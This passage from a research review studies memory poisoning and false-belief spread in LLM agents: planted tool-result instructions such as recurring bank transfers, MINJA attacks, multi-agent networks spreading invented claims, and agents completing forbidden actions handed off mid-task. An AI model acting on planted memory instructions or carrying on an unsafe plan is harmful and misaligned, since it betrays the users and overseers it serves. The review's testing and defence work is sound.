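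PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to judge inputs, did best, flagging 67.7% of the malicious inputs and 1% of the harmless ones. PIGuard caught 38.3% with almost no false alarms. CommandSans caught 52.3% but also flagged 45% of the harmless inputs, and DataFilter flagged harmless inputs (53.3%) more often than malicious ones (23.0%). The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the filters to detect memory poisoning. This cut CommandSans's false alarms to 8.7%, but none of the new versions caught more than 62% of the attacks.

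The filters mostly look for signs of an attack, such as a command. PromptArmor caught 84.4% of content with these signs and 42.5% of content without them.

A defence may also work only until the attacker learns about it. Pulipaka and colleagues added an optimised warning to the assistant's standing instructions, which lowered the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored planted memories from 95.0% to 6.2%. When they revised the attack to account for the warning, the rate rose again to 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same kind of warning, stored nothing in either test.

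### One planted text over many sessions

Most of these experiments plant a record and test it once. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) instead follow an agent through a series of 3 to 60 tasks. Each task has its own session, but the memory carries over. In the first session, the researchers add an instruction to the result of one tool call, such as to send $10 to a certain bank account whenever the agent works. The agent then does its ordinary tasks while the memory system stores, merges and links records as usual.

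The experiment compared five memory systems, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the main model, and used both a plain text and an optimised one. A second model had revised the optimised text for each memory system, using results from separate practice tasks. The table covers series in which all tasks come from one field, such as banking or travel. In each cell, the first percentage is for the plain text and the second for the optimised one.

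| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on after retrieval | Acted on in later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 / 97.9 | 89.8 / 93.4 | 23.4 / 47.1 | 21.0 / 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 / 100 | 33.4 / 30.6 | 23.2 / 30.4 | 7.8 / 9.3 |
| Letta | 98.9 / 95.7 | 64.9 / 72.2 | 23.6 / 64.1 | 15.3 / 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 / 77.4 | 56.7 / 71.7 | 13.9 / 29.3 | 7.9 / 21.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 / 98.9 | 86.2 / 92.8 | 23.7 / 32.1 | 20.4 / 29.8 |

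How often a memory system stores the planted text is a poor predictor of how often the agent acts on it. Graphiti stored the text almost every time but led to the fewest actions. It keeps whole sessions, but a search returns only short facts about how things are related, and these often leave out the planted instruction. Optimisation mainly made the agent more likely to act on the text after retrieving it. On Letta, this rate rose from 23.6% to 64.1%, while the retrieval rate rose by only seven points.

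The number of records carrying a planted instruction can also grow, for example when the agent stores a record of having acted on it. With the plain text, records written or altered after the first session appeared in 18 to 40% of the sessions that retrieved any planted content, compared with 37 to 63% with the optimised text. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records make the instruction look like an established practice. But an agent that acts on the instruction more often also leaves more records, so the records could also be a result of its behaviour.

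In series that mixed different fields, the agents acted on the text less often after 30 sessions than in the first ten on every system except Letta, where the rate stayed at about 15%. Letta puts a small block of core memory into every session, so the agent sees any text in that block without having to retrieve it through a search.

### The objection that the stores were nearly empty

Critics of this research argue that its tests make attacks unrealistically easy. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that earlier attacks assume access to the memory store or to the agent itself, for which the attacker would need the user's credentials. One attack that works through tool results has to store the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system that merges duplicates would defeat it. A related objection is that if the store holds little besides the planted records, almost any search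 will return them.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack on a health-record agent. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. They also ran the attack with six legitimate records already in memory. Four were general health questions, and two were correctly answered questions about the targeted patient. With these records, the attack succeeded in about 6% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and in none with Llama.

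With GPT-4o-mini, the legitimate records mainly displaced the planted ones. The agent retrieved three records per question, and these included a planted record in only about a quarter of runs, down from every run before. When the researchers had the agent retrieve ten records, every run again included a planted one, and success rose to 38%. That is still well below 62%, which suggests that correct examples weaken a false one even when the model sees both. With Llama, success rose from zero to 27% at ten records. The reason for the earlier zero is less clear. Llama's injection rate stayed near 100%, but the paper uses this rate to measure storage for Llama and retrieval for GPT-4o-mini.

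This is a very small study, with one pair of patients, one test question and 50 wordings of the attack. Some of its percentages, such as 52.94%, cannot be shares of 50 runs, so the number of runs is uncertain. Sunil and colleagues expect the millions of records in a real hospital system to make the attack harder still. That would be true if many of the records concerned the same patient, but a million records about other people may offer little protection, because the search retrieves similar records and an attacker can pick a patient nobody has asked about before.

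In a larger test, Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the first task. Storage of the planted text hardly changed, but on every system the agents retrieved it and acted on it less often than in the same series without the earlier conversations. On Letta, retrieval fell from 55.7% to 7.9% of later tasks, and the agent never acted on the text. Memora had the highest rate of action, at 5.3% of later tasks, but these tasks were spread across many runs, so 45.2% of the Memora runs contained at least one such action.

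So the objection holds for the early rates, which overstate the risk to an agent with a well-used memory. It applies less to the sleeper attacks, where the false memories competed with harmless ones. Even a low rate per task can be serious if the action is a bank transfer and the agent performs hundreds of tasks.

### Peers that do not intend an attack

The experiments with documents and tool results confirm that a peer needs no special access to get its words into an agent's memory and have them last. It is harder to say how often ordinary text lasts, because researchers wrote nearly all the test content so that agents would store it.

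Pulipaka and colleagues compared their optimised attack with a simpler one that places the false memory in an invented user review. When the assistant did the saving, GPT-5.5 stored the memory in 4.2% of cases with the simple attack and 99.8% with the optimised one. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 79.0% and 96.2%. Some models therefore rarely store the false memory unless the attack is optimised, while others often store it from the simple attack too. A real peer's advice would usually be even less refined than the simple attack, because the peer isn't trying to plant anything.

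The plausible false facts in MPBench come closest to an honest mistake by a peer because they contain no command, although the researchers wrote them to suit the agent's rule about what to save. OpenClaw stored and later used them in 0.5% of cases, and Hermes in 27.2%. Even a low rate per claim adds up when peers talk all day. At the OpenClaw rate, an agent would act on about one in every 200 such claims if a related request followed each one.

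For this reason, peers could also influence an agent more than the attack rates suggest. A peer can repeat its advice, explain it and be right often enough for the agent to rely on it, which the benchmarks do not test. The benchmarks also count only the behaviour the attacker wanted, so they would miss good advice that spreads in the same way, or a general change in how the agent works.

### How to run a test

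The following procedure avoids the main weaknesses of the early experiments. The tester should run it on a copy of the agent that has no access to real accounts and delete the copy's memory afterwards.

1. Write down the threat model. State whether the peer can write to the store, talk to the agent or only leave a document, and whether it can see the results and try again. Then choose the behaviour that counts as success. A transfer to one particular account hardly ever happens by chance, but an agent may recommend a particular hotel without any planted memory.

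2. Fill the memory with records from real use, including correct ones on the same subject as the planted content. Repeat some runs with an empty store to learn how much the other records protect the agent.

3. Deliver the content through the channel named in the threat model. Use a plain version and an optimised one, and give another copy of the agent neutral text of similar length. The plain version says more about ordinary peers, and the neutral one shows how often the agent would have behaved that way anyway.

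4. End the session and let the agent do other work before the test. Let any scheduled memory processing run as well. Test in the next session, after about ten sessions and after more than thirty, with requests both on and off the topic.

5. Record storage, retrieval and action in the same runs. Suppose that 200 runs lead to 60 stored records, 45 retrievals and 9 actions. The rates are then 30% for storage, 75% for retrieval after storage and 20% for action after retrieval, and the overall rate is 4.5%. If too few records survive the first step, place some in the store by hand to study the later ones, but report those runs separately.

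6. If the agent has a filter, pass harmless records through it too. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter that Sunil and colleagues built let no attack into memory, but it rejected all 23 candidate records, harmless ones included. With Gemini 2.0 Flash it accepted 82 records, of which 54 were malicious, and gave each of them the highest possible trust score.

7. Report counts as well as percentages. If the agent never acts on the planted content in 50 runs, the true rate could still be almost 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

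## Testing stores that many agents read and write

The poisoning experiments mostly follow a planted record inside one agent's memory. In a shared store, many agents read the same record, and most of them may never have interacted with its author. Suppose the reviewer writes its advice about driver X in a database that a dozen coding agents share. If one of them follows the advice and records "chose driver X for the billing service", the next reader finds two entries by different authors in favour of the driver.

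In this step, called write-back, an agent takes a claim from a shared store, accepts it, and stores it again as a new record. Later readers may then count records instead of sources. If one reviewer's endorsement doubles the odds that driver X is the better choice, three independent endorsements multiply the odds by eight. Three records that go back to the same reviewer should only double them, but a reader can't tell the two cases apart unless the records keep their sources. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that moving a private note into a shared store may also give a second agent evidence that the first collected for a different task.

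A shared store also makes testing harder. One write exposes every agent with access, so an exposed agent and an unexposed one cannot use the same store. The tester needs two complete copies of the group, one exposed and one not, and each pair of copies gives only one comparison, however many agents the group contains.

### An invented claim in a small network

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of this kind. (A different group wrote the position paper on memory architecture.) Each trial has six agents. One, the promoter, is instructed to argue for a false claim whatever the others reply. The other five are called "honest", meaning only that they were not told which side to take.

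The researchers used 540 claims about things that do not exist. Some are ordinary product news, such as a Xiaomi wristband called the Smart Band Rowan, and others are impossible, such as a largest prime number. The agents share a simulated web that at first holds only real background pages, none of which mention the invented things. Each agent also keeps a private note of up to 300 words.

In an opening round, the promoter publishes an article and sends messages. In each of the ten rounds that follow, an agent searches the web for the claim and reads the top three results, its neighbours' latest messages and its own note. It then accepts the claim, rejects it or declares itself uncertain, and rewrites its note. The model carries only this note from one round to the next, so each round works like a short session. An honest agent that accepts the claim also publishes a supporting article, which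 the others can find from the next round onward.

The ten models accepted between 0 and 9.1% of the claims when the researchers asked them directly, without messages, web or notes. After ten rounds, the honest agents accepted between 33.7 and 96.0%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. The starting figures were low partly because the researchers had dropped candidate claims that a small Qwen model accepted unaided.

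The table gives percentages for groups in which every agent could message every other. In the third column, the promoter ran on the same model as the honest agents. In the fourth, it ran on the small model Qwen3-8B, and the trials covered only 100 of the claims. For the last column, the researchers asked each honest agent afterwards to recommend three items of the relevant kind, and counted how often the invented item was among them. This question was applicable to 260 of the claims.

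| Model of the honest agents | Accepted when asked directly | Accepted after interaction | Same, with a Qwen3-8B promoter | Recommended the invented item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 84.4 | n/a | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 91.6 | 92.2 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 96.0 | 93.6 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 91.9 | 84.6 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 64.7 | 81.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 45.0 |
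| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 34.0 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 47.2 | 10.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 52.3 | 30.6 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 87.7 | 73.2 | 65.0 |

The recommendations matter because they are closer to behaviour than stated opinions are. Letting the agents search again before recommending lowered these rates by at most 5.4 points.

Acceptance also depended on which model wrote the promoter's articles. Claude Opus 5 accepted 47.2% of the claims when another copy of itself promoted them and 10.0% when Qwen3-8B did. Llama-3.1-8B, however, accepted more from Qwen3-8B than from its own copy. The sets of claims differed, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. So a model's acceptance rate in this test is not a fixed measure of how gullible it is.

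The set-up makes the claims easy to spread. The wristband is invented, so no page contradicts the promoter, and a search for the exact claim leads straight to the promoter's article. The test also includes no true claims, so it cannot show whether the more resistant models judge evidence better or would also reject true news about an obscure product.

### Which channel carried the claim

Yu and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with some of the channels closed. The table gives the percentage of honest agents that accepted, and the percentage of claims that all five accepted.

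| Open channels | Agents that accepted | Claims all five accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Conversation | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Private memory | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Web and conversation | 88.2 | 87.6 |
| Web and memory | 86.0 | 84.6 |
| Conversation and memory | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| All three | 84.4 | 81.7 |

The shared web was clearly the strongest channel. The memory-only runs could not show how well private memory preserves other agents' influence, because the honest agents received no messages or search results. Their notes could contain only their own earlier thoughts about the claim, so acceptance stayed close to the 4.1% that Qwen3-8B gives when asked directly, at 6.6%.

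The combined runs are not much more informative about memory. Adding memory to conversation raised acceptance by 2.3 points, adding it to the web raised acceptance by 1.0, and adding it to both lowered acceptance by 3.8. But an agent that can find the same articles in every round has little use for a note about them. The runs measure what memory adds while the source is still available, so they don't show whether memory preserves the source's influence once the source is gone.

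The last column shows that the five agents agreed on almost every claim even when only the web was open and they exchanged no messages. They ran on the same model and searched the same web with the same words, so they probably reached the same verdict for the same reason. Five agents accepting a claim in this way is hardly more evidence than one agent accepting it.

### After the promoter withdraws

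In further runs with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the promoter's activity from round 5 onward made little difference to acceptance. When the promoter stopped posting and sending messages at that point, acceptance moved by no more than 0.8 percentage points by round 10 at any of the four levels of plausibility. Acceptance was at most 2.6 points higher in runs where the promoter stayed active to the end.

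The claim persisted after its promoter was gone, but this test kept both the articles and the memories. The honest agents also went on messaging and publishing, and they could reread the old articles in every round. The result therefore shows that the claim persisted in the network as a whole, but not how much private memory contributed.

The missing test is to remove the articles and keep the memories. It belongs in a design with four versions of the same group after round 5, all without messages or new articles:

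| | Articles kept | Articles removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Memories kept** | Both can sustain the claim, as in the withdrawal test | Only private memory can sustain it: the missing test |
| **Memories cleared** | Only the shared web can sustain it | Neither can, so acceptance should fall to the direct-question rate |

The web-only runs come close to filling the lower left cell. Those agents had no notes and still accepted 85.0% of the claims. The study has no data for the upper right cell. If acceptance there fell to about 4%, deleting the articles would be enough to end the influence on Qwen3-8B, but if it stayed near 80%, deleting them would achieve very little. The HEARTBEAT experiments, in which saved notes misled fresh sessions without the forum thread, suggest that acceptance would not fall as far as 4%. Even so, a result for this cell might overstate how much influence memory carries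 in practice, because Yu and colleagues make every agent write a note in every round, while an agent that chooses what to save may save nothing.

The version without either store also needs a check for other ways agents could influence each other. According to Lin and colleagues, this influence can continue through shared files even when an agent's memory tool is switched off.

### When readers write the claim back

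Two of the trials that Yu and colleagues describe in detail show how write-back can persuade a cautious agent. In the first, an agent running on GPT-5.5 searched for the Rowan wristband and found the promoter's article and two background pages about other Xiaomi products. It said it was uncertain because it had no independent evidence. In the next round, articles by two honest agents had pushed the background pages out of the top three results, where they appeared with an article by the promoter. The agent had also received an accepting message from one of the two honest agents. It accepted and published an article of its own. Its private note still recorded that the first article did not look independently verifiable, so in this case the doubt remained in the agent's memory but the content on the shared web outweighed it.

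The second trial concerned Project Bindweed, an invented division of Amazon. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent first objected that only one source mentioned the division. One round later it found two articles and accepted the claim because "two independent sources now explicitly confirm" the division. The articles were not independent, since the promoter was the only origin of the claim in the network. The agent then repeated the claim of independent sources in its own article, where the next reader could find it.

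These are single trials that the researchers chose as illustrations. But write-back added very little to acceptance in the controlled comparison. On Qwen3-8B, acceptance was 83.1% when honest agents never published and 84.4% when they published after accepting. It was 80.4% when they could publish regardless of their view, including articles against the claim.

That comparison has two weaknesses, though. Qwen3-8B accepted the claim 88.1% of the time when only one of ten search results supported it, and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more did, so additional copies could not have raised the rate much. The promoter also published in every round, so agents found several supporting articles even when no honest agent wrote any. A fairer test would let the promoter publish only once and use a model that accepts a claim only after finding a second source, such as Claude Sonnet 5. If acceptance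 then depended on whether honest agents could publish, write-back would be the reason.

The articles in this study may also be more persuasive than what agents write of their own accord. Every author, honest or not, had instructions to state the claim directly and make the post convincing. A coding agent that logs its work in a shared database has no such instructions and might write "tried driver X, no problems so far".

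### Correcting a claim that has spread

Yu and colleagues also tested four ways to reduce acceptance, again on Qwen3-8B and with the promoter silent from round 5. Without any of them, 84.4% of honest agents accepted the claim at the end.

Two measures applied from the start had little effect. A reminder to judge independently and assess sources reduced acceptance to 79.7%, and labelling the original background pages as official reduced it to 83.4%. The label's weak effect makes sense because those pages never mention the invented thing. For example, an official page about real wristbands does not contradict an article about an invented one.

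The other two measures began after round 5 and addressed the specific claim. Adding one refutation article to the web reduced acceptance to 57.1%. A platform notice telling every honest agent that a review had found the claim false reduced acceptance to 27.8%. The notice also reduced the share of claims that all five agents in a group accepted from 81.5% to 10.9%.

An agent had to find the refutation among three search results, on a web that by then could hold 30 supporting articles (five from the promoter and up to 25 from honest agents), whereas the notice went straight into every agent's context. Some of the gap between 57.1% and 27.8% may also come from the wording of the two corrections. The model that wrote the refutations argued only that a post had failed to prove its claim, as the researchers had instructed, while the notice called the claim false.

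The notice may have worked because the agents deferred to the platform, not because they reconsidered the evidence. If so, a mistaken notice could suppress a true claim just as well. The study included no true claims, so it could not test this. The articles and memories also stayed in place, so an agent that joined later and had not received the notice would have found the same supporting pages.

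### How many further agents each agent affects

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number to judge whether a disease will spread or die out. For agents, it is the average number of other agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use it to explain how an unsafe plan could take over a group whose members seldom come up with such plans. In their account, one agent comes up with the plan by accident, and others receive and adopt it. An affected agent may later recover because it corrects itself or because somebody isolates or resets it. These changes all happen through the agents' context, while their weights stay fixed.

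The accident that starts a problem can be rare in any one decision and still be likely over many decisions. If the probability of an accident is *p* per decision and the group makes *M* independent decisions, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *M* is 10,000, this probability is about 63%.

What happens next depends on the reproduction number. When all agents are alike, it is

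*R* = *d* × *q*

where *d* is the average number of agents that receive the plan from one affected agent before it recovers, and *q* is the probability that a recipient adopts it. Suppose an affected agent sends its plan to two others before its operator stops it, and 40% of recipients adopt such plans (the figures are invented). Then *R* = 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Each wave is smaller than the last on average, and the expected total, including the first agent, is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents.

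If the same agent also saves its plan in a shared store where three more agents read it, the plan has five readers and *R* = 5 × 0.4 = 2. The first agent affects two others on average, those two affect four, and those four affect eight, until the group runs short of agents that have not yet read the plan. Chance can still end the spread early, since the probability that none of the first five readers adopts the plan is 0.6^5, or about 8%.

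A shared store also makes recovery less effective. An agent sends no more messages after its operator stops it, but other agents can still read its record. The count of readers in *d* must therefore continue until somebody removes the record, which may be long after the agent has recovered.

Wu and colleagues measured only part of this process. In 20 simulated office and technical tasks, they gave a model the history of a job in which an earlier agent had planned a forbidden action and was about to carry it out, followed only by the message "Continue". A modified Qwen model with weakened refusals had written these histories. For comparison, they also gave the model a legitimate task and, in separate runs, a direct request for the forbidden action. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model carried out the forbidden action.

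| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Unsafe job to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0 | 20 | 55 |

All four models were far more likely to continue an unsafe plan than to start one, and the epidemic account depends on this asymmetry. Each percentage comes from 20 runs, so a single run changes it by 5 points. The zeros are also weak evidence that accidents are rare. Wu and colleagues calculate that a model with no harmful runs in 20 could still have a true rate of up to 13.9%.

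These percentages aren't suitable values of *q* for a shared store, because the models received the plan as work already in progress, which may carry more authority than a peer's entry in a database. Incomplete histories also had much less effect. When the researchers cut the history off at a quarter, half or three quarters of its length, deepseek-v4-flash took no forbidden action in any of 60 runs, but it didn't finish the task safely in any of them either. With glm-5.3-flash-ioa, six of 60 runs were harmful, five of them after a cut at a quarter or half. In all six, the history broke off at a complete tool call. None of the 38 histories that broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text led to harm. Memory notes usually summarise past work and seldom contain a complete tool call.

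The experiment covers one handoff. The researchers make clear that no model passed a plan on to a third agent and that they did not measure recovery or the reproduction number. They also audited public set-ups for evaluating agents. Agents with separate tasks could sometimes exchange information, but the researchers did not observe a plan spreading that way.

In the network of Yu and colleagues, the promoter's articles could reach all five honest agents directly, so all five could accept the claim without any honest agent passing it to another. High acceptance there therefore does not establish a reproduction number above 1 either. To measure spread from one honest agent to another, a tester could remove everything the promoter wrote, keep the honest agents' articles, and bring in new agents that have never seen the claim. The number of new agents that accept the claim, divided by the number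 of honest agents that wrote the articles, would estimate the reproduction number. The estimate would hold only for a store with about as many readers as the test had.

### Preferences passed on through judging

Agents can also influence one another by judging each other's work. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) tried to measure how preferences spread this way. Three agents, all running on DeepSeek-chat, could answer tasks in five styles, such as step by step or with evidence. Each agent had a score for every style, and a higher score made it use that style more often. In each of 20 rounds, an agent answered a task in two styles and another agent picked the better answer. The program then raised the winning style's score by 8% and lowered the other's by 4%.

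Each agent in Liu's study had its own scores, and the agents passed only judgments to each other, although Liu describes preferences spreading through a "shared evaluation memory". The scores count as memory because they last beyond a round while the model's weights stay fixed.

Having another agent do the judging shifted the scores by an average of 14 to 30% of their original size. Liu then arranged the agents in a chain and multiplied the shifts at its three steps. The product averaged 0.0126 over four runs. In another arrangement, each agent judged the work of both others, and a measure of how evenly the agents used the five styles fell by 0.9 to 1.6%. Liu concludes that preferences fade along a chain but build up in a fully connected group.

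Neither result is convincing. The product of three fractions of this size is always small, and each fraction measures how far the scores moved but not in which direction, so the product does not track a single preference down the chain. In the fully connected group, the agents started with equal scores for all five styles, so any change makes the use of styles less even, whatever causes it. Liu also ran this arrangement only once.

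Random movement could explain much of the data. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the scores of paired agents still shifted by 16.9% on average, which was not significantly different from the 14.9% shift with real judges from three model families (p = 0.589). In another comparison, the real judges moved the scores more than the coin flips did (20.2% against 13.4%), but that difference was not significant either. Liu argues that the coin-flip runs still differ across the whole group, where they produced a lower overall figure than the real judges.

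Liu bases the claim of a cascade on that overall figure, expecting a cascade when the figure exceeds 1. But the calculation gives every agent an influence of 1 on itself, so even slight mutual influence between agents pushes the total above 1. Liu acknowledges the problem and reports the values without self-influence, which are closer in form to a reproduction number. These are well below 1, at 0.391 for agents on the same model and 0.296 for agents on different models, although the paper keeps the word "cascade". Any memory that updates after every round can drift at random like these scores, so a test of influence through such a memory needs coin-flip runs for each arrangement of agents, including the fully connected one.

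## Telling accumulation from mere persistence

Suppose ten reviewers recommend driver X to the coding agent, each in a different session. After the tenth recommendation, the agent may be more likely to choose driver X than it was after the ninth. Or it may be no more likely, because the effect has levelled off or the earlier records have disappeared. A test with a single exposure cannot distinguish these cases.

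### A model of stored influence

One line is enough to describe how influence builds up or fades:

influence next session = (1 − loss + self-copying) × influence now + new influence

Influence here is the number of records that favour driver X and still affect the agent. New influence of 0.2 per session means that one peer recommendation enters memory every five sessions. Loss is the share of present influence that disappears before the next session. Self-copying is the influence the agent adds by saving new records based on old ones, also as a share of present influence. With a loss of 0.10 and self-copying of 0.08, a hundred records would lose ten and gain eight by the next session, not counting any that peers add.

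If loss exceeds self-copying, the influence levels off at new influence / (loss − self-copying). Otherwise it grows without limit. The table starts from an empty memory and uses a loss of 0.10 and new influence of 0.2 (the figures are invented).

| Self-copying | After 10 sessions | After 20 | After 50 | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |
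| 0.08 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 8.7 | Levels off at 10 |
| 0.12 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 16.9 | 62.4 | Grows without limit |

After ten sessions the three cases differ by less than one unit, so a short test can confuse them. A more informative test is to stop the peers' advice while the agent keeps working. The influence then halves in about seven sessions without self-copying, and in about 34 sessions with self-copying of 0.08. With self-copying of 0.12, it doubles every 35 sessions, even without new advice.

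Dividing self-copying by loss gives the number of copies an average record leaves before it disappears, which is 0.8 in the second row and 1.2 in the third. This is the reproduction number again, applied to records in one memory instead of agents in a group.

Loss can happen when records expire or sink in the ranking as they age, when a user or a later result corrects them, or when newer records compete with them in retrieval. In tests by Yang and colleagues, for example, about 50 harmless conversations made agents retrieve a planted instruction less often. Self-copying happens when the agent follows a record and saves what it did, or when a program writes a new summary partly from an old one. OpenClaw's rule against saving recalled text as a new memory blocks one form of self-copying.

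The model is crude, because neither rate stays constant in practice and because there is a limit to how far records can change behaviour. An agent that retrieves five records at a time can read at most five in favour of driver X, however many the store holds. The number of records can therefore keep growing long after the agent's choices have stopped changing, so a test should measure both.

### Many small chances

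Influence can also seem to build up because a small chance recurs. In the HEARTBEAT study, with one false post in a feed of 20 and only a casual hint to save, 4.4% of the later sessions repeated the false claim. If an agent meets twenty such claims, the chance that it acts on at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.044)^20 ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. This assumes that the exposures are independent and that the records last, and either assumption may be wrong.

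Independence could fail because the 4.4% may be an average over very different agents. If one agent in ten has a 44% chance per exposure and the other nine have none, the average is still 4.4%, but only about 10% of agents would ever act on a false claim, however many they saw. The same would happen if a fixed habit, such as never saving forum posts, decided an agent's outcome every time.

The figure also falls if the records don't last. Suppose the agent has one exposure per session and each record has a 10% chance of disappearing per session. After twenty exposures, the chance that the agent still holds a record it would act on is about 32%, and it never rises above about 36%. The 4.4% is also very uncertain, since it probably comes from two runs in 45. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 15% per exposure, or 10% to 96% over twenty exposures if no records disappear.

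Even if the 59% were right, it would not show a growing effect, because each exposure has the same 4.4% chance as the one before. Buying more lottery tickets likewise makes a person more likely to win without improving the odds of any one ticket. To show accumulation, a tester has to find that the twentieth exposure works better after nineteen others than it would alone, or that several exposures to one claim move the agent further than a single one.

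### Agents that repeat their own records

Self-copying needs an agent that acts on its records and then saves the result. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents. One writes code to answer questions about patient records, one plans the path of a car, and one identifies attacks on a computer network. Each stores finished tasks and gives the model the ones most similar to the current task as examples.

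Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a stored task, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the stored output was right, but repeats the mistake when the stored output was wrong. They compared four rules for what to save, running each agent through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks done correctly.

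| What the agent saved | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial memory | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Whatever a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Only work that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything was worse than learning nothing, and the difference was clear for two of the agents. To find out why, the researchers ran a second version of the driving agent that retrieved the same examples but with correct outputs in place of the stored ones. The gap between the two versions measures the harm done by errors in the records. If the errors merely persisted, the gap would stay about the same. It widened over time when the agent saved everything or relied on the language model's approval to decide what to save, and it closed when the agent saved only correct work.

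This is good evidence of accumulation, but it leaves the cause open. The agent makes fresh mistakes on new tasks, and these enter memory whether or not it copies old ones. The driving agent's memory also began with 180 correct records, which made up a shrinking share of the total. A tester could measure copying separately by planting one distinctive error and counting the later records that repeat it. The mistakes were also the agents' own, not other agents', and most runs used GPT-4o-mini, an older model. A peer's bad example would enter memory the same way if the agent followed it and saved the outcome.

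The experiments on deletion show that it helps only when it removes the right records. One rule deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results. The network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when results were judged against known answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them, apparently because the rule then deleted useful records. Another rule deleted records that the agent rarely retrieved. It shrank the memories by more than half and changed performance by less than two points in most cases, but it would keep a faulty record that the agent uses often.

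### Errors that return in new rules

Many agents also store general rules that a model derives from past work. A faulty rule can lead the agent to act badly, and the model may then derive the same rule from the record of those actions. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. If it happens, deleting the original rule is not enough, because the records it shaped remain.

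Agents worked through ten rounds of text-based household, shopping and science tasks. In one comparison, the agent either stored the rules it derived or discarded them after the current task. Storing them lowered success in all four tests. With Llama-4-Scout, success on household tasks was 54.7% when the agent discarded its rules and 26.7% when it kept them. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, keeping the rules lowered success from 96.0% to 92.7% on household tasks and from 54.0% to 47.3% on shopping tasks.

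These results show that stored rules can do harm, but copying may not be the cause. In a further test, the researchers gave a Qwen3-Coder-Next agent a fixed set of rules vetted by GPT-5.5, and its success on the shopping tasks fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Rules in a fixed set cannot multiply, so persistence alone could account for a loss at least as large as the 6.7 points in the main comparison.

To look for the copying itself, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as faulty if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. They then checked whether rules derived under the influence of a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too. They were in most of the six settings, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make both the old rule and its successor look faulty. The paper also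 doesn't report how many rules were in each group.

The researchers write that the share of new rules that are faulty, given a faulty predecessor, is "not an offspring count, a causal effect, or a growth factor". For example, if 60% of the new rules derived from faulty records are faulty, but the agent derives only one new rule for every two it deletes, the faulty rules will still die out. A growth factor would have to include how often the model receives the affected records, how many rules it derives from them, how many of those the agent saves and how long it keeps them.

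### Biased feedback and records that act together

The agents described so far could learn only from their own results. An agent in use also hears from people and other agents, who may praise a risky shortcut because it worked. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such praise makes an agent less safe over three rounds.

Each test began with a memory that mixed correct and misleading records. Some tests asked the agent for advice, for instance on health or money, and others had it use tools such as email. After each round the agent's response went into memory, and the next round posed a related problem. In half of the runs, a simulated user also approved risky responses and complained about cautious ones. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was unsafe. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses for five open-weight models (three Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2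 and Llama-3.3-70B).

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 82.5 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| Advice, biased feedback | 83.0 | 88.9 | 88.2 |
| Tools, no feedback | 78.8 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| Tools, biased feedback | 78.1 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

Most of the unsafe behaviour was already there in the first round, before anything could accumulate. When the agents gave advice without feedback, saving their own answers made no difference on average. The rise in the tool tests is harder to interpret, because each round used different problems and those in the third round may have been more difficult. Running the third-round problems with the original memory would show whether accumulation caused the rise.

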